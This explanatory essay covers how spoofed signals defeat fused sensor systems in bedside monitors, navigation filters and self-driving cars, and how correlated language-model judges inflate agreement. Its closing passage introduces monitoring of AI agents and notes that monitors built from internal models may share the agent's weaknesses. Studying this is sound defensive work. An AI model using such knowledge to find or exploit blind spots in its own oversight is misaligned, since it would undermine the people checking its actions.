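An attacker has the same choice when a bedside monitor checks one waveform against another. In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) tested this check on 627 recordings from the 2015 PhysioNet challenge, each with both an ECG and a pulse oximeter signal. They altered the recordings by computer, so they knew what the monitor would have done without each attack.

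Two simple monitors for a stopped, very slow or very fast heart were compared. One uses the ECG alone, and the other sounds only if the ECG and the pulse show the same problem. The second monitor is stricter than the 2008 blood-pressure check, which let the alarm sound unless a usable pulse contradicted it. The first table shows how often each monitor sounded with no attacker.

| Recording | ECG alone | ECG and pulse must agree |
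|---|---|---|
| Real stopped heart | 88% | 65% |
| Real very slow heart | 85% | 56% |
| Real very fast heart | 82% | 20% |
| False alarm for a stopped heart | 52% | 4.5% |
| False alarm for a very slow heart | 42% | 0% |
| False alarm for a very fast heart | 40% | 20% (one of five) |
| Normal period before the alarm | 15% | 3.7% |

Requiring the signals to agree removed most of the false alarms but also missed many real emergencies, even without an attack. Detection suffered most at very high heart rates, where the program that finds beats in the pulse signal is least reliable.

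Ugwuabonyi and Perkins then simulated attackers who could alter one signal or both. In a replay, the attacker replaces the current recording with an earlier genuine one. In what they call spoofing, the attacker forges values outside the plausible range.

| Signal attacked | Kind of attack | False alarms created: ECG alone | False alarms created: agreement | Real alarms suppressed: ECG alone | Real alarms suppressed: agreement |
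|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Replay | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 38% |
| Pulse | Out of range | 0% | 5.5% | 0% | 45% |
| ECG | Replay | 6.0% | 0.2% | 36% | 26% |
| ECG | Out of range | 41% | 2.2% | 23% | 40% |
| Both, coordinated | Replay | 5.7% | 0.7% | 32% | 48% |
| Both, coordinated | Out of range | 40% | 37% | 23% | 28% |

The percentages for created alarms are out of all periods when the monitor would have stayed quiet without the spoofing. The percentages for suppressed alarms are out of all periods in recordings of real emergencies when the monitor would have sounded without the spoofing.

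The agreement rule works well against forged emergencies. An attacker who could alter only the ECG set off the ECG monitor in 41% of quiet periods, but the agreement monitor in 2.2%. An attacker who could alter both signals caused false alarms in 37% of quiet periods.

The same rule lets an attacker on the pulse channel suppress real alarms. That attacker could not affect the ECG monitor, but replaying old pulse data suppressed 38% of the agreement monitor's alarms. If the same share applied to very slow heart rates, the agreement monitor would catch about 35% of real cases under attack (0.56 × 0.62), compared with 85% for the ECG alone.

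The suppression figures for the agreement monitor come from only 47 periods, so the true rate for pulse replay could plausibly be from about 25% to 50%. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because the direction follows from the rule itself.

A signal-quality test like the one in the 2008 check might reject an out-of-range pulse, but a replayed pulse would probably pass.

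The detectors in the study also missed most replays. When set to flag about 10% of normal periods, none caught more than about 20% of pulse replays, and they did no better than chance on coordinated replays. A program that guessed which of the two signals an attacker had altered was right 86% of the time overall but only 54% for replays, so a monitor could not rely on it to discard the forged signal.

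A classifier trained on labelled attacks looked far better, with an F1 score (which combines detection rate and positive predictive value) of 0.97 for recognising attacks. But it recognised only two of the 92 periods that contained real emergencies, and labelled 71 of the 92 as attacks. If a hospital let this classifier veto alarms, it would silence alarms for the patients who most needed help. It would be safer to use the classifier as an escalating signal that prompts someone to check the equipment while the alarm keeps sounding.

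Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that stopping coordinated attacks probably requires information from outside the waveforms, such as cryptographic proof of which device sent the data. Such proof could expose a forged signal even if the signal looked normal. It would not help against someone who tampered with the sensor on the patient's finger, because the device would then send false data under its genuine identity.

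### How a navigation filter follows false satellites

Vehicles also combine signals by learned or calculated weights, without an explicit agreement rule. Aircraft and drones commonly use both satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A computer can work out the vehicle's position by adding up the inertial measurements from a known starting point, but small errors accumulate. Satellite positions are noisier from moment to moment but don't drift.

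A Kalman filter, the standard way to combine the two, weights each source by its expected error. In a simplified version with a single position along a line, it works as follows:

1. The filter takes its last estimate and uses the inertial measurements to predict the current position. The variance of this prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is P.
2. It compares the prediction with the satellite position, whose variance is R.
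3. It moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the satellite position. The share of the distance it moves is the gain, K = P / (P + R).

If P is 5 square metres and R is 20, the gain K is 0.2, so the filter moves one fifth of the way from its prediction toward the measurement. The update reduces the prediction's variance to 4. If inertial errors add 1 before the next update, P is 5 again and the gain stays at 0.2.

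*SSD* (2025), a paper on drone navigation security, notes that designers generally choose the filter's noise settings by running it offline and keep them constant in use. The gain therefore settles quickly and stays the same. It is a good weight for ordinary noise, but it does not depend on whether the satellite signal is genuine.

Suppose a spoofed satellite signal gives a position that is wrong by a constant 100 metres. The filter's error is 20 metres after one update, 67 after five and 89 after ten. The inertial sensors can't correct the estimate, because they measure changes in motion, not location. Each new prediction starts from an estimate that the false signal has already shifted.

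The disagreement also shrinks as the filter's error grows. At first the prediction and the satellite position are 100 metres apart, but after ten updates they are 11 metres apart. An engineer who looked at the filter then would see two sources in near agreement, although the satellite position is false and the prediction has been pulled toward it.

The usual defence is to reject a satellite position that is too far from the prediction. In this example, the normal spread of the difference is √(5 + 20) = 5 metres, so a filter with a 15-metre limit would have rejected the 100-metre error at the first update. This gives the inertial prediction a veto over the satellites. However, the test can't catch a false signal whose error looks like ordinary noise at each update, even if the errors add up. A very strict test may also reject genuine satellite positions after the inertial prediction has drifted.

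Designers can also keep a second inertial estimate that is never corrected with satellite data. This provides an independent check on the satellite position, but it becomes less accurate over time. An airliner's inertial system typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so after an hour, comparing the two positions would reveal a false satellite position that is off by ten miles but not one that is off by half a mile.

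### Satellite interference in aviation

*Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) calls interference with satellite navigation a major disruptor of commercial air travel that affects routes, maintenance and pilots' workload. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. The figures count different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the problem is growing.

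Interference includes jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal and leaves the receiver with no position, as well as spoofing, which gives it a false one. A missing signal is usually easier to handle than a wrong one, as with the failed pulse sensors in the bedside tests. A receiver can often detect that it has no signal, and the filter can then rely on the inertial sensors.

Jamming is still dangerous if the crew has nothing adequate to replace the lost signal. Four people died when a small medical plane hit a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, before dawn on May 14, 2026, as Funk reported in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the pilots had been warned to expect it. Experts said the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. Investigators will not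 name a cause until their final report, due in 2027, so the deaths can't yet be attributed to jamming.

Boeing has built a monitor into its aircraft's maintenance systems that records the type and location of any interference each aircraft experiences. Thomas and colleagues describe how the company collects these records from aircraft in service. The records give designers a large collection of real cases, which the missile-warning staff lacked, though attackers may change their methods.

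GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the defences. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. Some text messages between pilots and controllers lack strong authentication, so a forged message could, for example, cancel a flight's clearance. A pilot who checks a suspicious satellite position against a text message may therefore be relying on another signal that can be forged.

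### What camera and lidar agreement would cost

Self-driving cars face a similar problem with cameras and lidar. One possible defence is to accept an object only if both sensors detect it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often this rule would miss real objects when nobody is attacking. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and checked which of 187,544 real objects each found.

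| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Within 10 metres | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Beyond 50 metres | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |

A car that accepted any object found by either its camera or its lidar detector would find 68.8% of real objects. Requiring both detectors to agree would cut that to 37.8%. If an attacker then blinded the lidar, the car that accepted either detector would still find the 46.4% of objects that the camera detects, while the car that required both would find none. Better detectors exist, and the study counts only real objects, so it doesn't show how many false detections requiring agreement would remove.

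The harm from requiring lidar confirmation depends on the object's type and location. Close to the car, where mistakes are most urgent, the detectors agree on 71% of objects. The share of objects that only cameras detect is almost six times as large for traffic cones as for trucks. Requiring lidar confirmation everywhere would therefore miss a much larger share of small objects than the overall average suggests.

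Cao and colleagues turned such patterns into a map of how reliable each sensor is around the car, and used it to adjust the weights in four fusion systems. This improved their accuracy by up to 1.3 percentage points. Engineers can inspect the map before using it, unlike the weights inside a network. But the map describes how sensors perform when nobody is attacking them, and one of its inputs is the density of lidar points, which a lidar spoofer can change.

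### Attacks on one sensor of a fused system

Most of the systems in these tests feed data from both sensors into a network without requiring the sensors to agree. Training determines how much weight each sensor gets. In 2023, *Fusion is Not Enough* attacked such systems through the camera alone, challenging the common belief that adding a second sensor protects them. The camera seems the less useful target because these systems usually rely more on the lidar.

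*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the lidar alone. It used recordings from real drives to simulate attacks that add a phantom vehicle's lidar points and attacks that remove a real vehicle's points. Of the nine detectors tested, only LoGoNet also uses cameras. The ranges in the table cover attacks of different strengths.

| Detector | Data it uses | Accuracy without attack | Phantoms accepted | Real vehicles lost |
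|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One lidar scan | 65.7 | 10–32% | 77–100% |
| LoGoNet | One lidar scan and cameras | 68.6 | 11–37% | 68–100% |
| MSF-8f | Eight lidar scans | 74.4 | 14–54% | 54–99% |
| PTT | One lidar scan and 32 frames of earlier detections | 74.9 | 14–50% | 50–99% |

LoGoNet's unaltered camera images showed empty road where the lidar showed a phantom, and a vehicle where the lidar showed nothing. Yet the system did hardly better than CenterPoint against removal and slightly worse against phantoms. LoGoNet uses image details to improve what it finds in the lidar data, but it does not check whether the two agree. In effect, a lidar detection was close to being a sole trigger, and the absence of one was close to a veto.

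The removal figures may overstate the danger somewhat. Zhang and colleagues counted a vehicle as lost unless the detector's box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, so some "lost" vehicles may have been detected, but with a badly placed box. They also simulated the attacks rather than using spoofing equipment on a real car.

Under attack, detectors that were normally more accurate tended to lose fewer real vehicles but accept more phantoms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra phantoms result from a common training method, which copies objects from one scene and pastes them into another to give the network more examples. A network trained this way may learn to accept vehicles in places where they couldn't be.

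Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflect the problem. Under the strongest phantom attack, LoGoNet accepted 37% of phantoms, but its accuracy score fell only from 68.6 to 67.9 because it still found the real objects in the scene. Designers who want to know whether lidar alone can trigger braking have to test that directly.

A defence that fills in missing objects can apparently also make a detector more likely to accept phantoms. Zhang and colleagues gave one lidar detector a memory module that predicts which areas contain objects. For the widest removal attack, the share of vehicles lost fell from 87% to 82%. But the detector accepted more phantoms in five of the six tests, with the largest rise from 24% to 30%.

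### When training gives one sensor a veto

Training can leave a system almost entirely dependent on one sensor. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that BEVFusion, a widely used camera–lidar system, scored 0.564 on a scale from 0 to 1 with lidar alone and 0.011 with cameras alone. The trained network almost stopped recognising objects without lidar, although no designer had written a rule to that effect.

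Designers can change this choice. UniBEV, a different fusion system in the same comparison, scored 0.350 with cameras alone and 0.582 with lidar alone. These tests removed a sensor rather than forging its data, so they measure how well a system copes with a signal it knows is missing.

Systems that combine cameras with radar tend to depend on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated eight kinds of attack on the camera and three on the radar, one sensor at a time. The strongest camera attacks cut the accuracy of the two object detectors they tested by about a quarter, while the strongest radar attacks cut it by 4% and 8%.

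The reason is that those detectors use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar readings that match a proposal. This order of processing limits the radar to a corroborating role. A phantom that appears only on the radar has little effect, but a good radar signal also does little to help the system detect a real vehicle that the camera misses.

Systems that estimate distance use the radar more directly, but attacks on the camera still affected them much more. For one of them, the worst camera attack made the average error more than five times as large, while the worst radar attack increased it by 13%. Zhou and colleagues altered only images from the front camera, one of six on the cars that recorded the data. That may explain why object detection lost no more than a quarter of its accuracy, however strong the attack.

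### Attacks on both sensors, and repairs

If a car required its camera and lidar to agree, an attacker would have to make both show the same false object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated the result of such an attack in 400 driving scenes, and the fused system accepted the false object in 85.5% of them. They inserted the false data by computer, so the figure measures how the system responds to matching false data, not how often someone at the roadside could produce it.

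*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which a single physical object fooled cameras and lidar together, and later work that did the same to cameras, lidar and radar. It also describes a 2022 study in which spoofing the lidar defeated all eight systems tested, including those that also used cameras. In another study, delaying the lidar data by a single frame cut the accuracy of object detection by 88.5%, so a system that relies on two sensors should also check that their data describe the same moment.

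Some defences try to repair the fused data before the car uses them. *RESBev* (2026) reports that two kinds of attack lowered BEVFusion's score from 70.9 to between 51 and 52, but that it stayed at about 70.8 with a repair stage. Under a kind of attack that was not used to train the repair stage, the score was 45.2 without the stage and 70.8 with it. However, an attacker who knew about the repair stage could design an attack to get past it, and an average score can hide a failure to detect one important vehicle, as the phantom tests showed.

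Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the sensors against each other, estimating how reliable each one is at the time, and switching to a safe fallback when one is badly degraded. With LoGoNet, such a check would have provided a reason to doubt the phantoms. The car would still need a rule for what to do next, because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong.

### How many honest sensors are enough?

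A spoofer who controls one of two signals can trigger the action if either signal is enough, or block it if both must agree. No rule for two signals prevents both harms, so designers can only choose which one to risk, as Boeing did when it let either angle-of-attack sensor shut MCAS off.

Suppose the system acts when at least *k* of *n* signals fire, and an attacker controls *t* of them. To prevent the attacker from creating an action alone, *k* must be greater than *t*. To make sure that the honest signals can trigger the action alone, *k* must be no more than *n* − *t*. Both conditions can hold only if

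n ≥ 2t + 1

so the honest signals must outnumber the corrupted ones. One corrupted signal requires at least two honest ones, and two require at least three.

This guarantee assumes that honest signals are always right. In the next table, each signal instead detects 80% of events and fires on 2% of non-events, like B and C. An attacker controls one signal.

| Rule | Detection, no attack | One forced off | False alarms, no attack | One forced on |
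|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 96% | 80% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.0% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 64% | 0.12% | 4.0% |
| Any three of five | 94% | 82% | 0.008% | 0.23% |

Three signals are the minimum needed to prevent an attacker from fully controlling the decision, but they leave little margin for ordinary errors when signals are noisy. If the attacker silences one, detection falls to 64% because the other two must both fire. With five signals and a threshold of three, silencing one reduces detection only to 82%, and forging an alarm raises the false-alarm rate only to 0.23%.

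How the system combines the readings also matters. In one of Kallas's simulations, a network of 20 sensors bases its decision on the average of their readings, and two forged readings are enough to make it report an event that hasn't happened, because one extreme reading can move an average by any amount. The median, the middle reading when they are sorted, stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half of all the readings are forged.

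In 1990 the computer scientist Keith Marzullo worked out similar limits for sensors that report a range, such as "between 40 and 44 metres away". A correct sensor's range always contains the true value, so if at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least *n* − *f* of the ranges. Marzullo's method finds all the points that lie in at least that many ranges and reports the smallest range containing them.

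For example, suppose two honest sensors report 40–44 and 43–47 metres, and a spoofed one reports 90–94. Only the points from 43 to 44 lie in at least two ranges, so the result is 43–44 metres and the forgery has no effect. If the spoofed sensor reports 40–47 instead, every point in that range also lies in an honest one, so the result widens to 40–47. It still contains the true distance, but it is seven metres wide, while each honest range is four metres wide.

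A fourth sensor prevents this. Each end of the result must then lie in at least three of the four ranges, so at least two ranges contain both ends, and at least one of them is honest. The result can't be wider than that honest range. In general, *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1 to keep the result no wider than some honest sensor's range, which means more than two honest sensors for each corrupted one. With at least 2*f* + 1 sensors, the result is no wider than one of the reported ranges, but that range may be the attacker's. With fewer, the attacker can make the result as wide as they like.

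Moving vehicles are more complicated because different sensors measure different things. In 2014 the engineers Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi analysed when a computer can recover a system's true state, such as its position and speed, from a series of readings if some of the sensors are corrupted. This problem is called secure state estimation. If there is no noise, the computer can recover the state with *s* corrupted sensors only if the readings would still determine it after any 2*s* sensors were removed.

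The factor of two arises because an attacker can make two different states equally believable. Each state fits the readings if a different set of *s* sensors was spoofed. Only the sensors outside both sets can show which state is right, so they must be enough to determine the state by themselves.

If every sensor can determine the state alone, this condition again means that uncorrupted sensors must outnumber corrupted ones. A satellite receiver with inertial sensors does not meet it, because only the receiver measures the vehicle's absolute position, and no choice of Kalman gain can change that. To tolerate one spoofed source of position, an aircraft needs three sources, such as satellites, ground beacons and a camera that matches the terrain to a map.

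Detecting a spoofed source requires fewer sensors than correcting for it. An aircraft with two position sources can detect that one is wrong when they disagree, provided that the attacker controls only one. Two may be enough if the aircraft has a safe response that doesn't depend on knowing which source is wrong, such as warning the crew and climbing above the surrounding terrain.

All these limits are on the number of sensors an attacker can corrupt at once. A single attack may corrupt three position sources that get their time from the same satellites, or an ECG and a pulse oximeter that send their data through the same gateway.

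## When agreement counts as corroboration

A rule that requires a second signal is useful only if that signal adds evidence. It may add none if a spoofer forges both signals, or if facial recognition selects a man because he looks like the culprit and a witness then picks him out for the same reason. Ordinary faults can also produce false agreement, and engineers have modelled this since the 1970s.

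### Two signals with a shared cause

Signals B and C in the earlier example each fire on 2% of non-events, and both fire on 0.04% if their errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of each signal's false alarms have a cause that sets off both. That cause makes both fire on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of non-events. The remaining false alarms coincide by chance on (0.9 × 0.02)² = 0.03%. The total is about 0.23%, almost six times the figure for independent signals.

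With this shared cause, the "any two" rule raises 2,357 false alarms per million cases instead of 439, and its positive predictive value falls from 65% to 26%. Testing the signals one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each signal on its own is as reliable as before.

Halving both signals' false-alarm rates cuts joint false alarms by only about half here, compared with three quarters if the signals were independent. Adding a third signal that responds to the same cause, and requiring all three to fire, lowers the joint false-alarm rate only from 0.23% to 0.20%.

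This calculation uses the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the share of the component's failures that come from a shared cause, and βλ is the rate of those failures. In the example, β is 0.1.

Engineers mostly apply the model to missed events. Two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise because someone calibrated both wrongly, or because solids have blocked the connection they share. Shared misses weaken an OR rule, just as shared false alarms weaken an AND rule. If either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, and staff test them at intervals of τ, the average probability that both fail when needed is about

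[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

If λτ is 0.02 and β is 0.1, independent failures contribute about one in 9,000 and shared failures one in 1,000. With three sensors of which two must agree, the independent part triples. The shared part stays the same because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor. This assumption is too pessimistic for a cause that affects only some of them.

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a 37-question checklist for choosing β, which gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary, and that fixing one or two weaknesses may not change β.

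Those values may also be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested a β of 15% for gas detectors, fire detectors and process transmitters, compared with 6% or 7% in an industry handbook. In the example, raising β from 7% to 15% would almost double the rate at which B and C give false alarms together. But the new values rest on few failures (only 20 gas-detector failures belonged to shared-cause events), and the installations differed widely.

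### Grouping outputs by origin

An AI system can produce false agreement by itself. If it asks a model about one camera image four times and gets the same answer each time, it still has only one observation. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, address this with PACT, a method for robots that work with people. Before a robot hands someone an object, for example, PACT combines the evidence as follows:

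1. It converts each output into an amount of evidence for each possible action.
2. It uses records of where the outputs came from to group those with a shared origin. If X shares an origin with Y, and Y shares another with Z, all three go into one group.
3. Within each group, it keeps only the smallest amount of evidence that any member gives for each action.
4. It adds up the amounts from the different groups.

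Suppose two answers about one image give 4 and 3 units of evidence for handing over the object, and an answer about another camera's image gives 2. Counting every answer separately gives 9, while PACT counts 3 for the first image and 2 for the second, for a total of 5. If the system has eight copies of the first answer, separate counting gives 37 and PACT still gives 5.

The minimum follows from two requirements. An output alone in its group must keep all its evidence, and adding an output to a group must never increase the group's evidence. Any group can be built by starting with one member and adding the rest, so its evidence can't exceed what that member gave. Since this is true of every member, the most evidence the group can keep is the smallest amount any member gave.

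Keeping the maximum would also ignore exact copies, but one overconfident answer to a reworded question could raise the total. The minimum prevents that, but it also ignores a second look at the same image even when that look is informative. A missing output is also a problem because PACT treats it as zero evidence, which cancels the evidence from the rest of its group.

In the simulated version of the task, the robot then applies four checks in order. The first check that fails determines the robot's response, and the robot acts only if all four pass.

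| Check | When it fails | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The command has changed since the system gathered its evidence, or its timing is unknown | HOLD |
| Validity | A source gives an invalid or incomplete output | FALLBACK |
| Risk | The estimate of path risk is missing, although the command seems very clear | HOLD |
| Corroboration | All three sources confidently agree, but they come from fewer than three complete groups | CONFIRM |

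### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared origin

PACT depends on records because, as Jin and colleagues prove, no formula can detect a shared origin from the scores alone. Two identical outputs may come from one image or from two separate images. A formula that receives only the scores gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same result, although only the separate images should count twice. Adding each output's quality or reliability score doesn't help, because those can be identical too.

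The proof is correct, but it concerns a single decision. Designers can use many past cases with known answers to see whether two sources tend to be wrong together. The system therefore needs information beyond the current scores, but this can come from past cases instead of records of origin.

### What the tests of PACT found

Jin and colleagues tested PACT on recordings of robots handling objects. Two vision-language models answered four prompts about each camera image. Duplicating each answer until there were eight identical copies changed none of the 720 responses for either model. The minimum rule guarantees this result for exact copies, so the test confirms that the software follows the rule, but not that the decisions were right.

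Grouping made little difference to the decisions themselves. Of 60 actions that the robot should have carried out, PACT allowed 47 with the larger model and 43 with the smaller one, while counting every answer separately allowed 48 and 42. Neither method allowed a wrong action. Requiring the robot to have the right target had a much clearer effect. With the smaller model, this requirement removed all 66 actions aimed at the wrong target.

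Counting the evidence properly did not always improve predictions. On a larger set of 1,128 events, grouping answers by camera image raised the larger model's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points but lowered the smaller model's by 3.1. In 4 of 12 tests on handwritten digits, counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of predicted probabilities but made the system worse at ranking which answers to trust. Designers who chose a grouping by those two measures would therefore sometimes choose one that counts copies as separate evidence.

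The corroboration check did best in a test designed for it. In 2,400 simulated cases, all three sources confidently supported the same wrong action, and PACT asked for confirmation every time because two of them shared an origin. Without the check, the robot would have acted wrongly in all 2,400. In the other 28,800 cases, the check had no effect on the main measure of risk. The simulation had only two groups, so the sources could never meet the requirement for three. PACT would have asked for confirmation even if all three sources had confidently agreed on the right action.

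### Language models that make the same mistakes

Records can show that two answers came from one image, but they are less useful when two companies' models have learned the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

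Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern when GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges, each wrong on 8% of cases, would both be wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, two of these models would both be wrong on about 5%. In the beta-factor model, this is a β of about 60%, four times the value for gas detectors.

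A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For those three models, ρ is 0.56 and the effective number is 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With ρ at 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

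When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

A panel with more independent judges is not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six advanced models with five weaker ones to form a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

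A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

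Models may also agree on a multiple-choice question because one wrong answer is especially tempting. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer. Even with this adjustment, pairs among the 38 models failed together more often than expected by chance.

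Tieman and Markou could partly predict which pairs of models would fail together from the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. They measured how much better two models' texts compress together than separately, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Designers could use this measure to choose more varied models without labelled cases, but the relationship is weak, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance on average.

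### Declare dependence, estimate it or assume the worst

Designers who can't rely on independence can declare in advance which signals share an origin, as PACT requires. This doesn't require data on past failures, and inspectors can check the declaration before the system is used. However, a declaration can miss a connection. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published link between the models.

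Labels such as a model's family are an imperfect substitute for records. Jin and colleagues compared all 105 ways of dividing eight vision-language models into pairs, and pairing by family ranked seventh at matching the errors the models shared.

Someone also has to decide how broad a group should be. The handwritten-digit data contain six sets of measurements computed from the same picture of each digit. Jin and colleagues treated the six sets as separate evidence. Merging them into one group lowered one model's accuracy by 62.6 percentage points and another's by 7.1.

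Wrongly separating signals can be more dangerous than wrongly merging them. When Jin and colleagues corrupted half the groupings in their simulation, false separation led to wrong actions in 4.9% of cases and false merging in 1.1%. But merging has drawbacks too. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that analysts can overestimate shared failures because of uncertainty in how to model them, and that this can affect decisions about risk.

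Estimating dependence from past cases can reveal undeclared connections, but it takes many cases when errors are rare. With the shared cause described above, B and C would give false alarms together about 2.3 times on average in 1,000 non-events, with a 10% chance of never doing so. Language-model judges make more errors, so Hossain and colleagues needed only about 100 trusted labels for their methods.

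Even a good estimate of the average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated in one group of judges. As these errors became more common, the correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The panel's effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority decisions became less reliable.

In Kohli's tests, established voting methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers. Estimates of dependence are therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust agreement than for correcting the vote.

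Designers can also assume the worst. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997, combines two estimates, such as positions, when nobody knows how their errors are related. For independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂, a Kalman filter adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ to get 1/P, where P is the variance of the result. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

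1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and designers usually choose it to make the result as precise as possible. If two estimates each have a variance of 4, the Kalman filter gives a combined variance of 2. Covariance intersection gives 4, so the second estimate adds no precision under that method.

The method gains more when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, compared with 0.9 if the estimates were independent. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter safe limit for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter limit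 may exist.

Cautious combination applies the same idea to evidence for or against an event: it counts evidence only once when two sources may share it. Alarms from B and C would then add 3.69 to the evidence score instead of 7.38. If A is silent, the total is 3.69 − 0.92 = 2.77, just below the action threshold of 3, so the system would act only when A fires. Its detection rate would fall from 85.6% to 60%, a large loss if B and C are independent.

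A rough estimate of β may be enough to avoid that drawback. The designers in this example already accept 40 false alarms for each event that only A detects. If B and C still detect the same events, acting on the two together stays within that limit as long as less than about half of their false alarms share a cause. B and C could therefore keep that role if β were estimated at 10% or 15%, even if the true value were three times as high, but not if β were 60%, as it is for the language-model judges.

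## Combining several monitors of one AI system

Language models that judge the same text tend to make the same errors, so a panel of them may be little better than one. Monitors of a single AI system can differ more, because one can examine what the system writes, another what it computes internally and another what it does. Developers have to decide what each monitor may do alone and how to combine them. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors are now the main oversight of AI companies' own agents inside those companies. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches.

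### What each monitor reads

| Signal | What it draws on |
|---|---|
| Conversation classifier | The user's messages and the AI's replies |
| Probe | Activations, the numbers the AI computes internally on the way to each word |
| Reasoning monitor | The text in which the AI works through a problem before it answers or acts |
| Action record | The commands, file changes, messages and payments an agent makes |
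| Human report | What a user, employee or outsider noticed |

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, as logistic regression does. The AI computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into readable text.

One monitor may read several of these signals. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly have a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Human reports are slower and often arrive after the harm, but they can reveal a problem that nobody had built a monitor to detect.

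### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

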